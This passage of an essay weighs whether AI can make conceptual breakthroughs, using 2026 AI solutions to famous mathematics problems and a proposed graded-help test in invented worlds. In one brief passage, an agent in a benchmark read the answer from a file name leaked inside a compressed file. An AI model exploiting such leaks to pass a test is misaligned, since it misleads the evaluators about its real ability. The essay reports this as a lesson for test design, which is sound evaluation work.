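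In June 1905 Poincaré corrected a remaining mistake in Lorentz's treatment of electric charge. Einstein submitted his own paper the same month. He derived the equations from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light has the same speed for all of them. His theory did not require an ether, and it treated every observer's time as equally real.

A model with a 1904 cutoff would need hardly any new mathematics to arrive at special relativity. It would need to reinterpret the existing equations, which Lorentz and Poincaré did not do despite knowing them thoroughly. This makes the test a good one for conceptual change but a poor one for general inventiveness, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of inventiveness than a pass with an 1887 cutoff. Repeating the test with several cutoffs would show how much prior work a model needs.

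The example also shows that a system could keep the ether and still pass the Einstein Test, because Lorentz's equations, with Poincaré's corrections, are formally equivalent to Einstein's. Graders could separate the two theories by asking whether a clock driven by some unknown force would also slow down when it moves. In Einstein's theory the clock must slow down, because the principle of relativity covers every law of physics. Lorentz had to assume that other forces behave as electrical forces do.

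### What a pass or a failure would mean

A model with a training cutoff before 1907 could refute Zahavy's argument by passing the test once, provided the prompt gave no hint about falling or lifts. The developers would also have to rule out leakage, since a single later book in the training data would be a much more ordinary explanation for the pass.

A pass would be weaker evidence that the model could start the next revolution. The testers would have given the model a problem they knew could be solved with the evidence available at the time. Scientists choosing a problem today can't be sure of that. If AI systems repeated old discoveries but made no new ones, the obstacle might lie partly in physics itself, as Shalyt and colleagues suggest, or in finding the right problem, which the testers largely do for the model in a historical test.

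A failure is weak evidence that language models can't make such a discovery if the model tested would probably have failed anyway. A model that guesses at school science questions would almost certainly fail to find relativity even if language models are capable of it, so Hla's result should hardly change anyone's mind. A failure would be stronger evidence if the model could solve the ordinary problems of its period and its modern twin could follow the theory.

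A mixed result might be the most informative. Suppose a model repeatedly derived general relativity when its prompt included the falling observer, but never in thousands of attempts without it. This would be good evidence that the model could do the later work but not take the first step, as Zahavy predicts.

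## What the open problems solved by AI show

An open problem is in one respect a cleaner test than a historical one, because its answer can't have entered the training data from later books. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so they can't have been repeating published solutions, though they may still have had help. To judge how much they invented, we need to know who posed each problem, where the method came from, how much of the work was search, and whether other people now use an idea from the solution.

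### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled the problem in May. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points in a row, which make eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid, which makes 12.

Erdős did better with large grids by choosing the spacing carefully. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has four others at that distance. If the grid shrinks until a chess knight's move is one unit long, the point has eight. It has 16 if one unit equals √65 grid steps, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Larger grids leave room for numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways, which gives about this many pairs:

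n^(1 + C/log log n)

Here C is a constant, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep that term above a fixed positive amount. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model's method generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point, with coordinates a and b, corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers factorise much like whole numbers. Number theorists study larger systems with similar properties, whose members behave like points in a space of many dimensions. The model built grids in these systems, let the number of dimensions grow and projected the points onto the plane. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that suitable systems exist.

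*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the disproof's ingredients to earlier work, but counts the growing number of dimensions as new in this setting. Sawin, one of the paper's nine coauthors, explains that people missed this idea because the natural version of the method gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in any single one of the larger systems, so trying a few of them gives no sign that a growing sequence would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of dimensions grow, but found the idea too daunting. The edited record of the model's reasoning describes the enormous number of dimensions as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

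The experts describe its originality differently. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", while Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who explained the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, because almost everyone believed Erdős. These judgements are compatible if the model's achievement was to pursue an unpopular guess through a difficult construction, using concepts that number theorists already had.

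Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Since an expert could also try every possible hint of k bits, his rough formula is:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here t is the time the expert needs once the hint is right. For the unit distance problem, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and "let the dimensions grow but keep the primes small". Gowers guesses that the full list would be short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need a much longer list, because it brought unexpected tools into the field. By the formula, search can replace a hint of about 10 bits with a thousand attempts, but replacing a hint of 30 bits would take a billion.

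Four mathematicians have already used techniques related to the model's to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums in pairs but 42 different products. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. The approach is now a shared technique, but they used it to answer another old question, and it has not yet given mathematicians a new set of questions.

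### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity of a fluid with a density of 1, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called "blow-up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is roughly a century of agent time if they all worked throughout.

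The source of the method is in dispute. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result the day before. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved blow-up with an outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of misconduct. According to Live Science, he says that the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

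The dispute matters for judging originality because a short remark can contain the most valuable part of a proof. If people at OpenAI knew which approach was working and pointed the agents towards it, the agents did a great deal of difficult mathematics but did not find that approach themselves. If not, they did find it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the result is poor evidence of invention, though it is good evidence of mathematical power. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so his own construction also grew out of earlier human work.

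On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, proving with a great deal of help from AI that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the result attracted less attention than it might have because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### A proof that nobody has digested

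Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about a function that contains information about the prime numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, and mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite total. Apart from some zeros that are easy to locate, the function is zero only where the real part of s lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis states that the real part is exactly 1/2 at all of these remaining zeros. Their positions determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. Below one million, for example, the estimate is 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in the estimate for primes below N never grows much faster than the square root of N.

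Alpöge proved the hypothesis, and a broader version of it, with Anthropic's Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that the real part is never more than 3/8 from 1/2. The new proof took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). It consists of some 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checking programs have confirmed it.

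Gowers had explained in May why a proof like this would mean more than a counterexample. He first thought OpenAI's model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A system might find a counterexample by trying many things, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea. Three months later, The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reported that most of the celebrated results were still counterexamples. In August, for instance, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group. Group theorists had long wanted to know whether one existed. But Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, was already warning that language models could find difficult proofs too. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, so no single example could have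 proved it.

It is harder to say whether the proof contains a major new idea. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Most of the original's length was therefore unnecessary, and its line count is a poor measure of how many ideas it contains. For comparison, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof that took 14,831 lines, with two earlier theorems taken as given.

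In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If that belief is right, Alpöge and Claude have produced one or the other, and nobody has yet extracted it from the code. If the shorter version turns out to use familiar ideas in familiar ways, the belief was wrong, and solving a famous problem is weaker evidence of invention than mathematicians assumed. A second proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted in 900 pages without AI, might help to decide, but mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct and depends on a new concept that the AI proof doesn't use, the hypothesis can be proved without that concept.

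### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that doing so is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The proxy worked well for people because somebody who solved a famous problem had almost always found new insights, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that aims directly at solutions can get them without the rest of this process, especially if it rushes to announce them.

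The construct validity of solved problems as a measure of conceptual progress depends on who solves them. When only people solved them, a solution was a good sign of conceptual progress because people could rarely find one any other way. A system with different strengths may have other ways, such as trying thousands of approaches, so the same achievement no longer indicates the same ability.

One reply is that hard proofs often require new concepts, whether a person or an AI finds the proof. Guth and Katz's proof did, and Tao's remark in March suggests that he expected the same of the Riemann hypothesis. The signatories don't deny that AI may conceive new ideas, but they say such ideas would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them. Planck's 1900 derivation partly supports both sides. It contained the start of a new framework that no one recognised at first, and people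 had to understand the derivation to find it.

Others disagree about the goal. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, and that neither attitude is wrong. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood and could use machine-checked ones in the same way.

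That may be enough for normal science. It is less likely to be enough for starting a new framework, because people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know (Cohn 2026, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*). A mathematician who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can use it in other proofs, but has learned nothing from the proof about what to ask next.

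### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Williams counts 706 significant results. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent.

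By May, according to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars each. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the lists of problems differed and OpenAI's figure includes partial progress. Still, the October release makes it hard to dismiss AI's successes as a few lucky finds. Daniel Litt told Scientific American in May that the model "got lucky" with a problem where experts had missed something, but he also guessed that such problems would turn out to be less rare than people thought. The October release supports that guess.

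Litt also says that a mathematician follows curiosity to a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the most productive AI systems go through long lists of problems and solve what they can. The people who compile the lists have already done the problem finding. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, often had to decide what an unclear question should mean before anyone could solve it.

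A prompt can contain more than the question. Two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that since the summer a single prompt has been enough to solve some difficult problems. The sample prompt tells the model not to give up and suggests results it might build on. These suggestions are hints in Gowers's sense, so anyone who wants to credit the model with the whole idea would need to run the prompt without them.

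Rival systems can also reach the same result at almost the same time. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is, roughly, that some formulas that are easy to describe would take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Simonton's account of simultaneous discovery would fit this because the two companies' models were presumably trained on much the same mathematics. The companies may also have chosen the same problem because it was famous, or hurried after hearing about each other's work.

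### Physics and the laboratory sciences

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can quickly reject a false step, so a system can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to wait for experimental results. The empirical sciences have no equivalent checker, and AI results there are less certain.

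VentureBeat describes two results in theoretical physics from November. One concerns the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and most forces. Physicists often make calculations possible by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but the Standard Model treats left- and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce on a grid. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist working with OpenAI, supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

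The other is an 83-page paper on quantum gravity by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, who also worked with Astra. It proposes a quantum version of general relativity for empty space, built from regions that light rays mark out. According to the paper, the theory recovers Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit and reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. If the theory holds up, it would be a candidate for a new physics framework made by AI, the category that Shalyt and colleagues left empty.

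Physicists still dispute the paper. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so matching the formula shows that the paper agrees with other theories, not with observations. Physicists have been looking for a quantum theory of gravity for most of a century, so neither the human nor the AI contributor had to discover that one was needed.

In the best-known laboratory example, from 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread to many species of bacteria. It suggested that these pieces use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria. The team had already found this in unpublished experiments. The hypothesis was correct and useful, but the biologists had posed the question, their earlier papers contained part of the answer, and understanding it required no new concept.

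In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers from five disciplines for signs of AI's influence and found little. Apart from some changes in vocabulary, most trends that began before 2023 continued. For example, the variety of topics in physics and mathematics stayed about the same. This is weak evidence about new frameworks, because one revolutionary paper would hardly affect such averages. The data also end in 2025, before the results described here.

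Campbell and Simonton's theory would predict that AI makes more progress in mathematics than in other fields. But companies have also put enormous effort into mathematics because it is easy to score, which may partly explain the difference.

### Which predictions failed

Several forecasts of what AI could not do are now testable. Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Scientific American stated in May that groundbreaking ideas remained beyond language models. Tao (2026) reports in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* that in October the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences listed work that will still need people, including identifying promising questions and providing key ideas.

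| Prediction | Evidence by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis may last until 2050 | Wrong by 24 years |
| AI is suited to counterexamples, not to deep proofs | Refuted by the Riemann proof |
| People must provide the key ideas | Wrong for unit distances, disputed for Navier–Stokes |
| Groundbreaking ideas are beyond language models | Unsettled until mathematicians understand the Riemann proof |
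| People must identify the promising questions | Untouched |
| A language model can't propose a new physical principle | Untouched |

These results don't test the prediction about questions, because people had posed every one of these problems, often decades earlier. Proofs in pure mathematics don't bear on the last prediction, which is Zahavy's. The unit distance result doesn't refute Djajadikerta's claim that AI systems stay within the concepts people used to record their data, since the model worked with existing number theory throughout, but the Riemann proof still could.

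In May, Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He also bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not level off soon. That bet looks right so far, but it was about solving problems rather than building theories.

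## Designing tests that could settle the question

Existing tests supply different amounts of human framing. For example, the open problems in mathematics came with their questions already written, while UNSATZ let agents choose variables. Each result shows what a system can do with that much help, but not whether it could have managed with less. In a *graded-help test*, testers would give the system very little human framing at first, then add one piece at a time until it succeeds. The score would be the amount of help it needed.

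Parts of this idea have been published. Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, proposed testing whether models can make general proposals from "tiny hints". *PhysGym* (2025) varied how much agents knew about a physics problem beforehand and found that more knowledge generally helped, especially on hard problems. In *InquiTree*, an agent that makes wrong moves receives up to four hints, the last of which names the right move. The five levels described below, the example world and the "handover" check are new proposals, but most of the controls come from published tests.

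### Two tests that already vary the help

The closest precursor, *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026), places agents in an invented world with five areas and teaches them the theory that every object works independently at its own rate. The theory fits the introductory cases exactly, but groups of objects actually belong to hidden individuals. Each individual can act only once per clock tick, so it takes turns among its objects. Each area has an anomaly with a plausible local explanation. At the end, the agent must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

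In some runs the agents also received a document describing the hidden law in general terms. Without it, eleven models gave up the taught theory's central claim in an average of 46 per cent of runs, but none proposed the hidden individuals or rewrote the variables. With it, they intervened about three times as often but made only about one more of the eighteen possible findings. No system got all three predictions right within 200 actions. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's coding tool, rewrote the variables in five of eight runs without the document. It made one fully correct prediction when it had 600 actions, the document and some of the evidence gathered in one place.

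Even the agents given the most help nearly always failed, so the final prediction can't show which piece of help they lacked. A graded-help test needs worlds that capable systems usually solve when given the most help. A script can collect the necessary readings in this world in 39 actions, but the people who wrote it knew the law, and nobody has tested the world on human participants.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told their agents less about what to look for. The agents can push balls around a simulated room and build tools, and are told only to explore and report what they learn. One physical law is altered in 14 of the 15 rooms. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of runs, and eleven other models never did. When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered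 laws and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent.

The percentages imply 7 and 12 successes out of 42, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even if the difference is real, nobody can tell whether the instruction or the clue caused it. A graded-help test would add the instruction and the clue separately.

### Five levels in an invented world

Imagine a storehouse of lamps, seeds and dyed cloth. Its keepers believe that an object's condition depends only on its age, the number of days since someone made it. A seed sprouts at 12 days, and a lamp's brightness halves every ten:

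brightness = 100 × 2^(−age/10)

This is exactly right for objects that have never touched each other. But the keepers' concept of age combines two things, the time since an object was made and its *wear*. Wear normally grows by one a day. When two objects touch, the more worn one passes half its wear to the other:

w₁ → w₁/2 and w₂ → w₂ + w₁/2, where w₁ > w₂

If a lamp with a wear of 20 touches a new lamp, both end up with a wear of 10. The old lamp brightens from 25 to 50 and the new one dims from 100 to 50.

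| Level | Help added | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and instruments | The keepers' theory, storage records, a light meter, tongs, and a routine job forecasting next month's brightness |
| 2 | The anomaly | "Lamp 17 is 20 days old and reads 50 instead of 25." |
| 3 | The question | "What besides the passing of time can change an object's condition?" |
| 4 | The variables | "Record wear separately from age, and record which objects have touched." |
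| 5 | The principle | "Contact moves wear between objects but never creates or destroys it." |

At level 1, the system has to notice that some lamps on a crowded shelf give the wrong readings, and decide that this matters. The records also include errors from a faulty meter, so not every oddity is worth pursuing. At level 2, lamp 17 has already been identified, but the system may reasonably suspect the meter or the date on the label, and it can check both.

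At level 3, the system might suggest that old lamps draw fuel from new ones. This would explain why an old lamp brightens when it touches a new one, but it also brightens when it touches a new seed, which contains no lamp fuel. The seed then sprouts after two days instead of twelve. Warmth from the lamp could explain the early sprouting but not the brighter lamp. To explain both, the system must think of wear as something that can move, and it must split the keepers' concept of age in two, much as Black separated heat from temperature, a split that the test supplies at level 4.

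At Level 5, the system only has to find the amount. The true law is halving, but the obvious guess is that wear evens out, as heat does. Both give the same result when one object is new, so the system has to try two used objects to tell them apart. If their wear is 20 and 4, evening out gives both 12, and two lamps would each read 44. Halving gives 10 and 14, and the lamps would read 50 and 38.

A system that succeeds only at level 5 can do normal science in this world but has not shown that it can invent a concept. If a system fails at every level, including level 5, it probably lacks some ordinary skill, so its failures at the other levels are only weak evidence that it cannot invent concepts.

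To succeed, a system would have to predict the results of new combinations of contacts. A system can sometimes do that with a formula, without having the right concept, so the test should also include a *handover*. The system writes a one-page account of its theory, and the testers give the page to a fresh solver working on a different problem in the same world, such as why some dyes fade early. If solvers do better with the page than without it, the concept is useful beyond the problem that produced it.

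The lamp world is only an illustration. A strong model might solve it at level 1, and a real test would need dozens of harder, unpublished worlds.

### Controls

Scientists should take the same test as the AI, under the same conditions. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 problems from six fields, each starting from an observation that challenged experts' understanding, so the test begins at about level 2. GPT-6 Astra's explanations scored almost as high as published research for predicting data (47.4 against 48.8 per cent), but supported far fewer of the insights that experts had listed (29.4 against 69.7 per cent). However, the agents had at most four hours per problem, while the human figures reflect everything researchers had worked out so far. Many of the listed insights also came from that research. This is good evidence that models predict better than they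 explain, but it doesn't compare a model with a scientist who has the same time and tools. An invented world makes that comparison possible because no scientist has a head start in it.

People can't forget a hint, so each person would have to receive the five levels in order. This also saves money. A human attempt at a TasteVal task cost about $9,100. At that price, a separate group of 53 people for each level would cost $2.4 million, while one group of 53 going through all five would cost about $480,000. Models should also take the levels in order, for comparison with people, and then again with a fresh copy at each level.

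A second control is random recombination. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) picks research topics at random and has a language model write them up. It combined "emergent", "theory of mind" and "variational inference" into the title "Emergent Theory of Mind in Disentangled Latent Spaces via Variational Inference", which sounds like a real paper. In the lamp world, a program could combine the recorded quantities at random, fit each combination to the data and submit the best. If a model did no better than this program with the same number of attempts, its result would show only that the world was easy to guess. Elaborate systems should also have to beat a plain model with the same budget, because *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods often matched complicated ones at improving programs.

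Testers should not tell the model about the anomalies, and they should include some worlds that have none. In the room where Yang and colleagues changed nothing, their judge rejected 36 per cent of reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. One model decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it. With enough normal worlds, testers could calculate the sensitivity measure d′, which separates real noticing from a habit of reporting oddities.

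Testers also need to check that the answer is not already available, which they can do by giving a model the description of a world without any data and asking for the world's law. In Li and colleagues' version of this check, a model that knew only the world's vocabulary stated none of the rules. Files can also reveal the answer. While Zhang and Li were developing their reversed data sets, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

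Finally, testers should measure how well the judges agree before scoring anything. Li and colleagues compared their AI judge with labels that three experts had agreed on. The κ was 0.88 for whether an agent's notes stated a finding and 0.75 for whether the notes tied it to evidence. This is far better than the agreement on research questions, probably because the judge was looking for a specified statement. But the experts worked together, so nobody knows how well they would have agreed separately.

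Judging novelty is much less reliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found their verdicts highly unstable. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models gave reasons similar to experts' but scored ideas quite differently, and avoided calling anything highly novel. Such judges would be useless for finding new paradigms. The graded-help test scores predictions and handovers instead, and uses judges only to check what a theory states.

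### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a test compares two groups whose true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many independent cases:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
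| 15% and 39% | 53 |
| 16.7% and 28.6% | 193 |
| 1% and 4% | 424 |
| 0.1% and 0.4% | about 4,350 |

The first row uses the rates at which later research answered two of Mao's sets of questions, and those sets of 125 were large enough to detect the difference. The second uses Astra's results with and without guidance, and 42 runs were far too few. In the third row, one rate is four times the other, yet detecting the difference takes eight times as many cases as in the first row.

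Repeating a test in the same world adds less information than running it in a new one. If each world has m runs, and results from the same world have a correlation of ρ, the total number of runs must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times larger than if every run used a different world. With a correlation of 0.5, 36 worlds with three runs each would give about as much information as 53 independent cases, and so would 30 worlds with ten runs each. Testers should therefore spend their money on more worlds rather than more runs per world.

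Real breakthroughs are too rare to count this way. Wolf guesses that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year across all of science. If the usual rate were known to be 1.5 a year and AI doubled it, detecting the change would take nearly seven years of counting, even if everyone recognised each breakthrough immediately. Small studies can measure only the more common steps towards a breakthrough, such as noticing a planted anomaly.

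### Questions and theories frozen in advance

Success in invented worlds would not show that a system can do the same with nature. Forward-looking tests could show this, because nobody knows the answers yet. Mao's 200 frozen questions are one such test, and the second half of the Einstein Test is a proposed one, but neither scores a theory by its predictions.

A new test could do this by using experiments that scientists have already scheduled. Before a telescope or particle collider reports its data, people and AI systems would submit theories that give a probability for each possible result. The score would be:

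score = log₂ [P(result | new theory) / P(result | accepted theory)]

If the accepted theory gave the actual result a 1 per cent chance and the new one gave it 50 per cent, the score would be log₂ 50, or about 5.6. Three independent results like that would favour the new theory by 125,000 to 1. A theory that makes the same predictions as the accepted one would score zero, so this test would miss some reinterpretations, including much of the difference between Einstein's 1905 theory and Lorentz's.

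The test would need to limit how many theories each entrant can submit. If an AI system submitted 1,000 worthless theories and each had a 1 per cent chance of looking successful by luck, about ten would. The testers should also decide in advance how and when they will measure whether other researchers use a theory.

### Do the scores predict discovery?

A system might do well on separate tests of problem finding, anomalies, analogy and concept formation but never discover anything. Researchers could check whether the tests predict discovery by giving them to scientists. If the tests are valid, people who have introduced influential concepts should score higher than colleagues of similar age and training. Researchers could also test young scientists and follow them for ten years or more, as Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi did with art students. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 people.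 AI models are a poor substitute for people in these studies because there are few developers, and each developer's models resemble one another.

The tests should also predict discovery better than general ability does, because otherwise an ordinary exam would work just as well. To check this, researchers would need to compare forecasts based on general ability alone with forecasts that also use the four scores. The comparison should use people or systems they had not used to fit the forecasts.

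How to combine the scores is also uncertain. Suppose a discovery takes four steps, one for each capacity, and success at each step is independent of success at the others. System A succeeds 80 per cent of the time at three steps and 10 per cent at the fourth, while System B succeeds 50 per cent of the time at each. A has the higher average, 62.5 per cent against 50, but it completes all four steps only 5.1 per cent of the time, against 6.3 per cent for B. An average could therefore rank the systems in the wrong order.

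An experiment would be more convincing than a correlation. Developers could train a system on one capacity, such as forming concepts, and see whether it then needs less help in new worlds and does better on frozen theories. If only its concept scores rise, the concept test probably measures something that matters little for discovery.

### What different results would mean

| Result | What it would suggest |
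|---|---|
| Models often succeed at level 1, and random recombination does not | Simon is right that search can reach new concepts. Zahavy's claim becomes much less plausible. |
| Models succeed at level 5 but never at level 4, however many attempts they make | This is what Zahavy predicts. Simon would have to identify the missing heuristic. |
| Models succeed at level 4 but not at level 3 | They can find a principle but not the variables to state it in, which fits Battleday and Gershman's "hard problem". |
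| Success at level 1 rises with the number and variety of attempts | Campbell and Simonton are right that a supply of varied guesses matters. |
| Practice in a simulated body reduces the help a model needs | Physical experience helps, as Zahavy expects. If diagrams help just as much, Farmer's view is more likely. |
| Scientists need as much help as the models | The worlds are hard for everyone, so the models' failures show no special weakness. |
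| Random recombination does as well as the models | The worlds are too easy to guess, and the test needs replacing. |
| Models succeed in invented worlds, but their frozen theories fail | The invented worlds may be unlike real science, or nature may be short of discoveries that current evidence can support. |

Testing scientists' frozen theories as well would help explain the last result. If they failed as often as the models' theories did, the difficulty would probably lie partly in physics, as Shalyt and colleagues suggest. If they succeeded, the invented worlds would more likely be the problem.

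Zahavy could also object to the first row, since he limits his claim to the physical sciences and a simulated storehouse has little to do with physics. The test should therefore include worlds with forces, motion and collisions, like those Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) designed for *DiscoverPhysics*. The best model passed half of those worlds within five attempts and did worst where something important, such as a type of particle, was hidden.

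### Paradigms are recognised only in retrospect

Critics could object that nobody can identify a paradigm when someone first proposes it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that scientists have ignored or misunderstood discoveries that came before their field had the concepts to accept them. The working definition has the same difficulty because it depends on later use.

One response is to wait and count citations. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced what is now usually called the *disruption index*. It assumes that after a paper replaces earlier work, people cite the paper and stop citing the work it built on:

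D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both, and n₃ is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 60, 10 and 30, D is 0.5. The index runs from −1, when all these later papers cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when none of them cite the references.

The index has serious faults. If a database has lost the paper's reference list, all 70 papers that cite it appear to cite none of its sources, and D rises from 0.5 to 1. In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported that disruption had declined for decades, but other researchers replied that missing references in old records explained much of the decline. Longer reference lists also tend to lower the index, because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of the same sources, so an author can raise the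 index by leaving out references.

The index also fails to distinguish inventing a framework from replacing one. In Park and colleagues' analysis, the double helix paper scored 0.62, but Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper scored −0.22. That paper is a foundation of density functional theory, which physicists and chemists routinely use to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids. The index is at best one piece of evidence, and it becomes available late.

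In an invented world, testers don't have to wait decades to see how a concept gets used later. They can hand it to other solvers and find out within days whether it helps, including on problems the inventor never saw. This measures usefulness, but not whether a real scientific community would adopt the concept.

### AI may not invent the way people do

The five levels follow a human order, from anomaly to question to variables to principle, but an AI system may not need those steps. Feynman reached Einstein's equations without Einstein's thought experiment about a falling observer. In Li and colleagues' world, Fable 5.1 made its one correct prediction without a finding that the designers' route relied on.

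For this reason, the graded-help test should score only the final theory. Testers could also give some copies of a model the hints in a different order, or one at a time. If a model did better with the variables alone than with the anomaly and the question, the human order would be wrong for that model, and its level would be misleading. A hint could even make a model do worse, just as the fortress story made Gick and Holyoak's participants less likely to think of other solutions.

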